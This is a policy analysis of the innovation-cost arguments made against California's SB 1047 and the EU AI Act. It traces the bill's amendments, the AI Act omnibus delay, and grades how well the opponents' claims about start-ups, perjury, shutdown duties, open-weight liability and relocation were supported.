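# Claims that AI safety rules would cost innovation: the fights over California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

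## The two laws and the kinds of support a cost claim can have

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and the European Union's AI Act are attempts to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. SB 1047 dealt with possible catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers a much wider range of products and uses, and in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of it. Critics of SB 1047, like companies that wanted the AI Act delayed, argued that safety rules would stifle innovation or hand the lead in AI to rivals, above all China. Defenders of the rules answered that safety and innovation do not conflict. Both sides were predicting how particular duties would affect particular companies, so this section describes those duties first.

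### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Developers produce such a model by training it, a long computation that adjusts its numerical parameters, and the legislature used the size of that computation to decide who had to comply. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing would also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. A state agency would reset the computing thresholds from 2027, but the bill itself set the dollar minimums, which would rise with inflation. A start-up that spent less than these amounts on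 any one model therefore had no duties as a developer, however capable the model was.

The legislature targeted what it called "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

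Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that described the developer's tests for critical harm. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

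Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, raised a special difficulty. The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care also covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, regardless of who ran them.

The state's Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat. For a model just over the $100 million floor, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and an injunction. A developer needed no state permit to train or release a model, but had to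 send the Attorney General its redacted protocol before training and its first signed statement within 30 days after release. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations on thresholds and audits. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Legislators amended the text ten times between March and August, so an objection from June may be about wording that was no longer in the bill by September. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September,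 objecting in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that, among other things, it singled out models by size and cost. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law for frontier developers.

### The AI Act and its first timetable

SB 1047 sorted models by computing power, while the AI Act sorts AI mainly by use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The many remaining systems are minimal-risk, and the Act barely regulates them.

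A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes CV-sorting software for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. In either case, the provider must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements.

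The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which are models usable for many tasks and include frontier models. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires every provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models in that class must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the Act doesn't add a minimum training cost. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

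Article 113 of the Act originally set its duties to start in stages; SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces the original wording. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, was due on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for regulated products were to follow a year later.

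### The AI omnibus and what it left alone

On 19 November 2025, after a campaign that included a letter from chief executives of European companies, the Commission proposed to change that timetable in the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI omnibus. Much of the problem was that the harmonised standards were late. These are European technical standards that a company can follow so that authorities presume it complies with the law. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the Commission first wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when standards or other aids were ready. The rules would start six months (for Annex III uses) or twelve months (for regulated products) after the Commission confirmed this, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

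Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. It dropped the floating dates and made the final deadlines the fixed starting dates.

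| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; a new ban on AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
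| High-risk: uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement mostly concerns high-risk uses, which have little to do with how powerful a model is. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the postponed rules apply to a frontier developer only when it sells a system for one of the listed uses or products. One smaller delay affects frontier developers directly, giving those with generative systems already on the market four more months to mark AI-generated content.

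The omnibus did not change the dates of the general-purpose duties. It rewrote other parts of Article 113, but the general-purpose chapter still applies from 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Within that chapter, legislators changed only Article 56(6), on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers may still rely on one that passes. The law firm Cooley also lists the general-purpose duties among those the omnibus left unchanged, along with the AI Office's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026.

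The European delay is therefore limited evidence about SB 1047, because the EU did not postpone the general-purpose chapter, the part of its law most similar to the Californian bill. In recital 40 of the regulation, legislators justified the delay by writing that missing standards and authorities risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". That reason concerns the cost of complying before those standards and authorities are in place. It does not address whether the same duties would cost too much once the standards are ready.

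### Four claims about cost

People who warn that a rule will harm innovation may mean any of four things, and evidence for one seldom supports another.

People who say a safety rule would cost innovation may mean compliance costs, the money a company spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a developer already tested whether its models could help with weapons and published a safety protocol, its cost of complying with SB 1047 would have included only the extra work, perhaps the audit and the signed statements, and not the whole budget of its safety team. Invoices and timesheets can in principle show the amount.

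They may mean that the rule deters projects, so that a company decides not to train a model or not to offer it in a certain country. This is harder to document, since a missing product leaves little evidence and companies abandon projects for many reasons. Claims about spending and deterrence often appear together. Niestadt cites the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for the view that accumulating regulation both raises compliance costs and creates barriers to market entry. But whether a compliance cost stops a product depends on how profitable the product would be, as well as on the size of the cost.

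Another claim is that companies or investment will move away, but moving does not necessarily take a company outside the law's reach. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to anyone who places AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company that moves its head office from Paris to London but keeps its EU customers therefore keeps its duties under the Act. SB 1047's definition of a developer likewise did not depend on where the company had its offices. Founders and investors might still leave because they take one law as a sign of more to come, but that claim is about expectations and needs separate evidence.

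The last claim is that a safety rule helps rivals. Someone who makes this claim has to show that the rule slows the regulated companies, that the rival escapes it or is less burdened by it, and that the rival is close enough to benefit. Showing a loss at home is not enough, because a rule that burdens every seller in a market equally may leave their ranking unchanged.

### Four grades of support

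These claims differ in how much support they have. A claim is asserted if the speaker gives no support, and argued if the speaker gives a mechanism or cites a legal text. It is estimated if it comes with a figure and a stated method, and observed if someone has measured the outcome.

An invented example shows how a claim can gain all four kinds of support. Suppose a country requires an outside audit of hiring software before each new version goes on sale, and 50 companies sell such software there. The claim is asserted when a vendor's chief executive tells a parliamentary committee, without giving a reason, that the rule will drive small vendors out of the market. It is argued when the company's lawyer points out that an audit costs the same for a vendor with five customers as for one with five thousand, so the burden is heaviest on the smallest. It is estimated when a trade association collects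 quotes from auditors, multiplies the average of €60,000 by two new versions a year, and predicts ten exits because ten of the 50 vendors have published profits below €120,000. The outcome is observed two years after the rule takes effect, when 46 vendors remain, compared with 48 out of 50 similar vendors in a neighbouring country without the rule. The comparison suggests that the rule accounts for about two exits.

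The grades describe how well a claim is supported, and a claim at any grade can be true. The chief executive was right that some vendors would leave. The association used the better method, but its estimate was still far off, perhaps because vendors raised their prices or released one version a year instead of two. If they released fewer versions, the rule deterred some work while driving out hardly any vendors, and a count of surviving companies would not show that effect. The observed figure is also open to dispute, since a difference of two companies could be chance.

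The kind of support a cost claim can have also depends on the law it concerns. SB 1047 never took effect, so claims about its cost can rest only on estimates. For the AI Act's high-risk duties, the only observable costs before December 2027 are those of preparing for them. Frontier rules already apply, with the AI Act's general-purpose duties in effect since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026.

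## What opponents of SB 1047 said it would cost

Between March and September 2024, trade associations, investors, AI developers, academics and members of Congress wrote to California legislators and the governor to oppose SB 1047. They predicted that the bill would burden start-ups, require developers to guarantee the safety of their models under penalty of perjury, and end the release of powerful open-weight models. They also expected it to drive companies out of California and fragment the national market as states adopted different rules.

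Many of their objections concerned wording that legislators later changed. The table compares four versions of the bill. It draws on the final text and on the California Legislature's 5 June draft, which shows the deleted May wording. It also draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the bill for a hearing on 18 June and sets out the next round of changes.

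| | 16 May | 5 June | 20 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or performance equal to such a model of 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, but a state agency may reset the computing figure from 2027 | Same |
| Fine-tuning that makes the fine-tuner responsible | None | More than 25 per cent of the original computing | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
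| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual signed document | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Shutdown duty | Copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Any covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

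Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four points on which opponents had misdescribed the bill: how confident developers had to be that their models were safe, what perjury meant, how far the shutdown duty extended, and which developers were covered. It also acknowledged that earlier drafts had real faults. Under the May text, for example, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much another company altered it.

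### Whether the bill covered start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would reach start-ups. Its chief legal officer wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless", since many AI start-ups had raised more than that to train their models. The firm added that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", so anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to it. It expected the bill to cover more companies as computing grew. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier.

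Parts of this argument don't match the bill's wording at the time. The floor applied to the market price of the computing for one model, not to the money a company had raised. A start-up could raise $300 million, spend it on salaries, data and three training runs of $60 million each, and never train a covered model. The three models in the firm's count were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4, none from a small company. The firm had also compared their entire training with a threshold meant for fine-tuning. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing needed for a model to be covered.

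The bill defined derivatives broadly but gave duties only to developers. The claim about "anyone" who modified a model is based on confusing the two. The broad definition made the original developer responsible for more, without making every user a developer.

Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the cost of fine-tuning was better founded. From 20 June until the August amendments, the bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a developer, however little those operations cost. It would also have let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, change that number from 2027. Brookings treats the firm's complaint as a misreading of the word "developer". That is fair for small modifications, but the bill did lack a dollar minimum, and legislators then added one that no agency could alter. Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor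 of the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations.

The firm also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. But with a dollar floor, cheaper computing has the opposite effect for models trained from scratch. If prices halve, a training run that cost $150 million costs $75 million and is no longer covered. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that one company could face regulation for training a model above the threshold, while a competitor that trained its own more cheaply six months later would face none.

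The claim about start-ups was strongest before the bill was amended on 5 June. The May text set no minimum training cost, and it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, a small company might have reached that performance cheaply and become subject to the whole bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how Wiener removed the performance test and added a $100 million minimum for training cost. Brookings writes that the original definition depended only on computing power, which omits the performance test and so understates how well founded the early objections were.

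In March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, predicted that the bill's treatment of derivative models would lead to fewer new models and entrench the largest companies. The early text exempted derivative models from most duties, so a start-up could avoid those duties by building on a large company's model but would face them if it trained a rival. The dollar floor added later removed this problem for most start-ups, but a young company planning a first model at $150 million would still have had the same duties as Google, with fewer people to carry them out. Andreessen Horowitz contrasted large companies' "armies of lawyers" with start-ups' expensive outside counsel, but did not estimate what that counsel would cost.

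By late August the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, was stressing indirect effects. Its *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators before the final votes, warned that the bill's impact would "flow downstream" to start-ups, small businesses and academics who would lose access to the newest models. This version of the claim depends on whether large developers would stop releasing models for others to build on, not on whether start-ups had duties of their own.

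### Guarantees and perjury

Chamber of Progress wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". One reason it gave was that the early text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The other was that developers had to judge whether a model would have such a capability before training it, when there was nothing to test. R Street's coalition later wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could use their models for various harmful purposes.

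The text that the Senate passed in May let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That is less than a guarantee, but it is a lot to assert about a model that doesn't exist yet. On 5 June legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". R Street's coalition was criticising a text that already had the $100 million floor, which the same amendment added, so "guarantee" was wrong by then.

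CalChamber called the exemption a "catch-22" because developers had to test a model to qualify but could not train it until they had qualified. The committee's analysts quoted the objection, agreed that the timing was confusing and proposed removing the exemption, which legislators did. But CalChamber went too far in concluding that the rule prevented companies from training frontier models altogether, because the exemption was optional. A developer without the exemption could still train a model after securing it, writing a safety protocol and meeting the other duties, as long as no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

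Critics argued that the bill's safety standard and perjury clause together could send developers to jail. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who wrote that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The criminal exposure was real, since the June draft expanded the crime of perjury, according to the legislature's summary. But a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know to be false. Wiener answered that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury.

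Andreessen Horowitz accepted most of that but argued that the document itself would be difficult to write. An officer would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might cause, and to the chance that the company's precautions would fail. These are judgments, and a prosecutor might later accuse the officer of knowingly omitting a danger. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every imaginable risk, making the documents less informative. The firm cited research finding that, beyond a certain amount, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Brookings acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor could have misused the clause but noted that perjury charges are rare.

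The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left the state's ordinary rules on false documents in place. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected this change to reduce safety rigour and increase legal certainty.

CalChamber still found the standard too vague, and asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. In *Open Letter*, a petition to Newsom with 228 listed signatories, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the bill would discourage new approaches to AI safety because developers would be safest in court if they did what everyone else did. The final text gives this some support. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider whether the developer's protocol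 was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of similar models. A better method would count in a developer's favour only if the court recognised it as better.

### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, which opponents called a "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. She also expected the bill to be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students and researchers depend on open-weight models. In a statement summarised by the California Chamber of Commerce, researchers at Californian universities feared that companies would release fewer models for them to study.

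Brookings lists the claim about the shutdown duty among four misrepresentations of the bill but admits that this case is "more ambiguous". On the day Li's article appeared, the duty applied to derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but to "a covered model" without that condition. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out the difference four days earlier. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to shut down a model whose weights it had already given away, which is impossible. Wiener had said that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control, and the August amendments added that condition for covered models.

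The firm also wrote that companies would have to build a shutdown mechanism into every model, because they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. But developers choose the size of a training run in advance, and the bill asked for a reasonable estimate of the run's price at the start. The firm also feared that hackers would exploit the mechanism. In June the committee's analysts had addressed open-source developers' separate worry about kill switches in the models they downloaded. They wrote that the amended definition let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, so downloaded copies would not contain it.

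### Liability for open-weight models

The liability argument still applied after the shutdown duty was amended, because it concerns what happens after release. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch how people use it, improve its safeguards and withdraw it, but a company that publishes the weights can do none of this to the copies. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If someone then used such a copy in an attack, a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care when it released the weights. The same model would therefore carry more legal risk as an open release than as a paid service.

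The committee's analysts, who supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", gave some of the best evidence for this objection. They cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's initial training at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's initial training data. Yet under the bill, the original developer would stay responsible for the model's safety until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing for the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible", the analysts wrote. They responded by letting a state agency revise the threshold as evidence accumulated.

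CalChamber compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm. The claim about automatic liability was wrong by 23 August, because the final text required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gives the example of a malicious actor who modifies a safe model but could as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case, but might be if the open model had made the attack substantially easier.

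Brookings replied that the bill changed little, because ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, already required AI developers to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That argument is weak for this bill, because mass casualties are not a purely economic loss and most victims would have no contract with the developer. But the bill would have added to existing law by letting the Attorney General seek penalties based on the cost of training. It would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to the model's users, so an open-weight developer could not have protected itself through its licence.

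There was therefore a credible reason to predict that companies would release fewer open models, even under the final text. The Markup reports that Meta, which had released the widely used Llama models, told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage such releases. R Street's coalition said that the bill would ban no existing open model but amounted to a gradual "phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The bill's sponsors answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish the weights of any covered model if it first tested the model for safety. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder to the extent that a jury would find it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restriction.

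Supporters saw that as the purpose of the rule. Opponents feared that companies would also hold back safe models because they could not predict what a jury would decide years later. The dispute is about how many safe models companies would hold back, and neither side offered a number.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, cited a federal report on open weights in a letter that the committee's Democrats published. The report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) explains that the report recommended collecting more evidence before regulating open models. That recommendation is a reason to wait, but it doesn't establish what SB 1047 would cost. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI,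 also expressed deep concern about the bill while discussing its possible benefits and risks.

### A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model

To see how the wording affected a small company, suppose a large developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A medical start-up downloads the model and spends $2 million on fine-tuning it to read patient records, which at the same price buys 2 × 10^24 operations.

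Under the May text, the start-up's version was a derivative model, so the duties before training did not apply to it. The large developer remained responsible for what happened to its model. To qualify for the exemption, it would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities that might emerge only after experts fine-tuned the model.

Under the August text, the start-up had no duties as a developer either. Its fine-tuning used a fifteenth of the 3 × 10^25 operations required to count as a developer, and cost a fifth of the $10 million minimum. The large developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives of its model. Read literally, the oddly drafted final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the start-up's copy. But it also counted a copy "combined with other software", and a medical product would almost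 certainly combine the model with other software.

If the company later spent $40 million, or 4 × 10^25 operations, on a new version, it would still have had no duties under the May text, but the August text would have made it a developer that had to write a safety protocol and pay for an annual audit. The amendments relieved small fine-tuners but brought in large ones, which corrected the fault that Brookings had identified.

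The dollar floor would have become important as computing got cheaper. If the price fell to a tenth, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $3 million. A start-up that spent that much would have become a developer under the June text but not under the August text, which set a floor of $10 million.

The bill's text shows whether this start-up had duties, but not whether the large developer, facing the liability described above, would have published the model's weights. If the developer had kept them private, the start-up would have had to pay for access to the model, choose a weaker one or give up the project. Any of these would have harmed a company that the bill did not cover. Estimating that harm would require knowing how developers decide whether to release models openly and how much legal risk affects those decisions.

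### Companies and investment leaving California

Google wrote in a letter to legislators, quoted by The Markup, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Y Combinator and the founders feared that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz offered more evidence, noting that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that Tesla and other companies had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. All of this happened before SB 1047 existed. It may show that companies leave the state, but it doesn't show that a rule for models costing more than $100 million would make them leave.

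Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both pointed to Europe. Lofgren wrote that the risk was "not entirely speculative", because Meta had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models there, a decision she attributed to Europe's precautionary rules. Andreessen Horowitz also gave Apple as an example, but the article it cited was about a possible delay under the EU's "big tech law", a competition statute. Both cases concern companies withholding a product from a market, so they are better evidence that Californians might have had to wait for some models than that developers would have moved away.

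The closest thing to an observed departure is in *Open Letter*. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California in response to the bill. The move was unfinished, and the report of it comes from a signatory who was seeking a veto. Another signatory wrote only "Don't make us leave California!"

Wiener had argued that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that they could, because the text did not make doing business in California a condition of coverage, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. A court might have agreed about a company that trained and sold its models entirely elsewhere, but the argument would have been weaker for a company that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians.

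Several opponents cited large sums when discussing the state or national economy. R Street's coalition warned that even a marginal shift of start-ups could hurt a state budget that relied on taxing capital gains. A CalChamber alert that Publicnow reposted gave 2023 figures for one AI-related sector: 111,259 employees, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. These figures describe the size of an industry or the possible value of a technology. Calculating the cost of SB 1047 from them would require an estimate of the share the bill would drive away or prevent, which the opponents who cited them did not give. Opponents who warned of foreign competition, mainly from China, gave no such estimate either.

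Wiener's reply was no better supported. He recalled that technology companies had threatened to leave when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and said "That did not happen". He may have been right, but he cited no count of companies or jobs, and a privacy law affects different businesses from an AI safety law.

### A patchwork of state rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August that began by stressing its support for federal regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the next day of a "potential new patchwork" of rules and said the bill would duplicate federal efforts. CalChamber agreed, citing companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If each state set its own tests, thresholds and reporting deadlines, a company selling nationwide would have to meet all of them or apply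 the strictest everywhere.

That mechanism is sound, but it requires at least two sets of rules that differ. None of the three named another state's law that conflicted with SB 1047. In the summer of 2024 the federal measures they preferred were mostly voluntary, so a developer had little to reconcile. Duplicate requirements also need not conflict, since a developer that had already run a test for a federal institute could have used the results in California. The committee's analysts found that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The final text required developers to consider federal guidance, and it did not apply where federal law pre-empted it.

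Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's burdens on constitutional grounds. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Commerce Clause, a state law may be invalid if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. The firm called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" and the benefits "essentially nil". It listed the bill's duties and penalties as the burdens, but did not quantify the burdens or the benefits. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to weigh them.

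Some opponents objected to any state law on the subject, and no amendment could have met that objection. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

### What the veto message said about innovation

Most of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave for refusing to sign concern safety. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

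Newsom referred to innovation in three places in his veto message. Near the start, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. After discussing smaller models, he added that the bill came "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". At the end, he spoke of protecting people "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He didn't explain how the bill would curtail innovation, and he gave no cost figure. He didn't mention start-ups, open-weight models, perjury or companies leaving California. He rejected the argument against state action, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

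The reasons Newsom stressed in his veto message would have favoured a wider law. A bill that covered smaller models, or particular uses of AI, would have imposed duties on many more companies than SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, pointed this out on the blog thezvi and recalled that Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect". Mowshowitz concluded that the stated reasons were not the real ones, and suggested concern for industry, lobbying or presidential ambition instead. The mismatch is clear from the message, but his explanation for it is a guess. The message provides no independent support for the opponents' predictions about cost.

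### The grade of support for each claim

The table lists each claim, a grade for the support opponents gave it, and what the August amendments did about it. No claim is graded "estimated", because the figures opponents cited did not measure the bill's cost.

| Claim | Source | Grade of support | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill would cover start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz | Argued, from the text and computing trends | Met for small fine-tuners; true only of a start-up spending above the floors |
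| Developers had to guarantee safety | Chamber of Progress; R Street Institute | Argued, from early drafts | Mostly met; doubts about "reasonable care" survived |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator and founders, in The Markup | Asserted | Met; legislators removed the perjury clause |
| The shutdown duty would prevent open release | Li, in CalChamber; Andreessen Horowitz | Argued, from ambiguous wording | Met |
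| Liability would deter open release | CalChamber; Meta, in The Markup | Argued | Narrowed, but survived |
| Companies and investment would leave | Google, in The Markup | Asserted | Survived |
| Companies would leave or withhold models | House Science Committee Democrats; Andreessen Horowitz | Argued, from cases under other laws | Survived |
| One company had begun to move its offices | Quesnelle, in *Open Letter* | Asserted, by the company's founder | Not applicable |
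| State rules would fragment the market | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; CalChamber | Argued, without a conflicting state law | Survived |

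## What companies and governments said when asking to delay the AI Act

Most of the European campaign concerned a law already in force, whereas opponents of SB 1047 were trying to stop a bill. Companies asked for more time rather than repeal and gave two reasons, often without distinguishing them. They said nobody could follow the rules properly yet, because the standards, guidance and national authorities that companies needed were late. They also said the rules would cost too much even with all of these in place.

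A delay helps companies with the problem of late standards far more than with the cost of complying. Suppose a company that sells CV-sorting software spends €100,000 in 2026 on testing and documents, based on its own reading of the Act. In 2027 an official standard requires different tests, and the company spends another €40,000 redoing the work. Waiting for the standard would have saved the €40,000. The €100,000 is the cost of the rule itself, and a delay only moves it to a later year. A company that finds €100,000 too high needs lawmakers to change the duties, so a delay helps it mainly by giving them time in which they might do so.

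### Objections to the draft law

Before the Act was final, its critics focused on cost and said little about readiness. The European Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023. About two weeks later, more than 150 executives asked it to pull back, as Fortune (2023) reported. The heads of Siemens, Renault and the French AI developer Mistral signed the open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The signatories objected most to the draft's duties on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They wrote that companies would face "disproportionate compliance costs" and liability risks. Innovative companies might then move abroad, investors might withdraw, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity, they argued.

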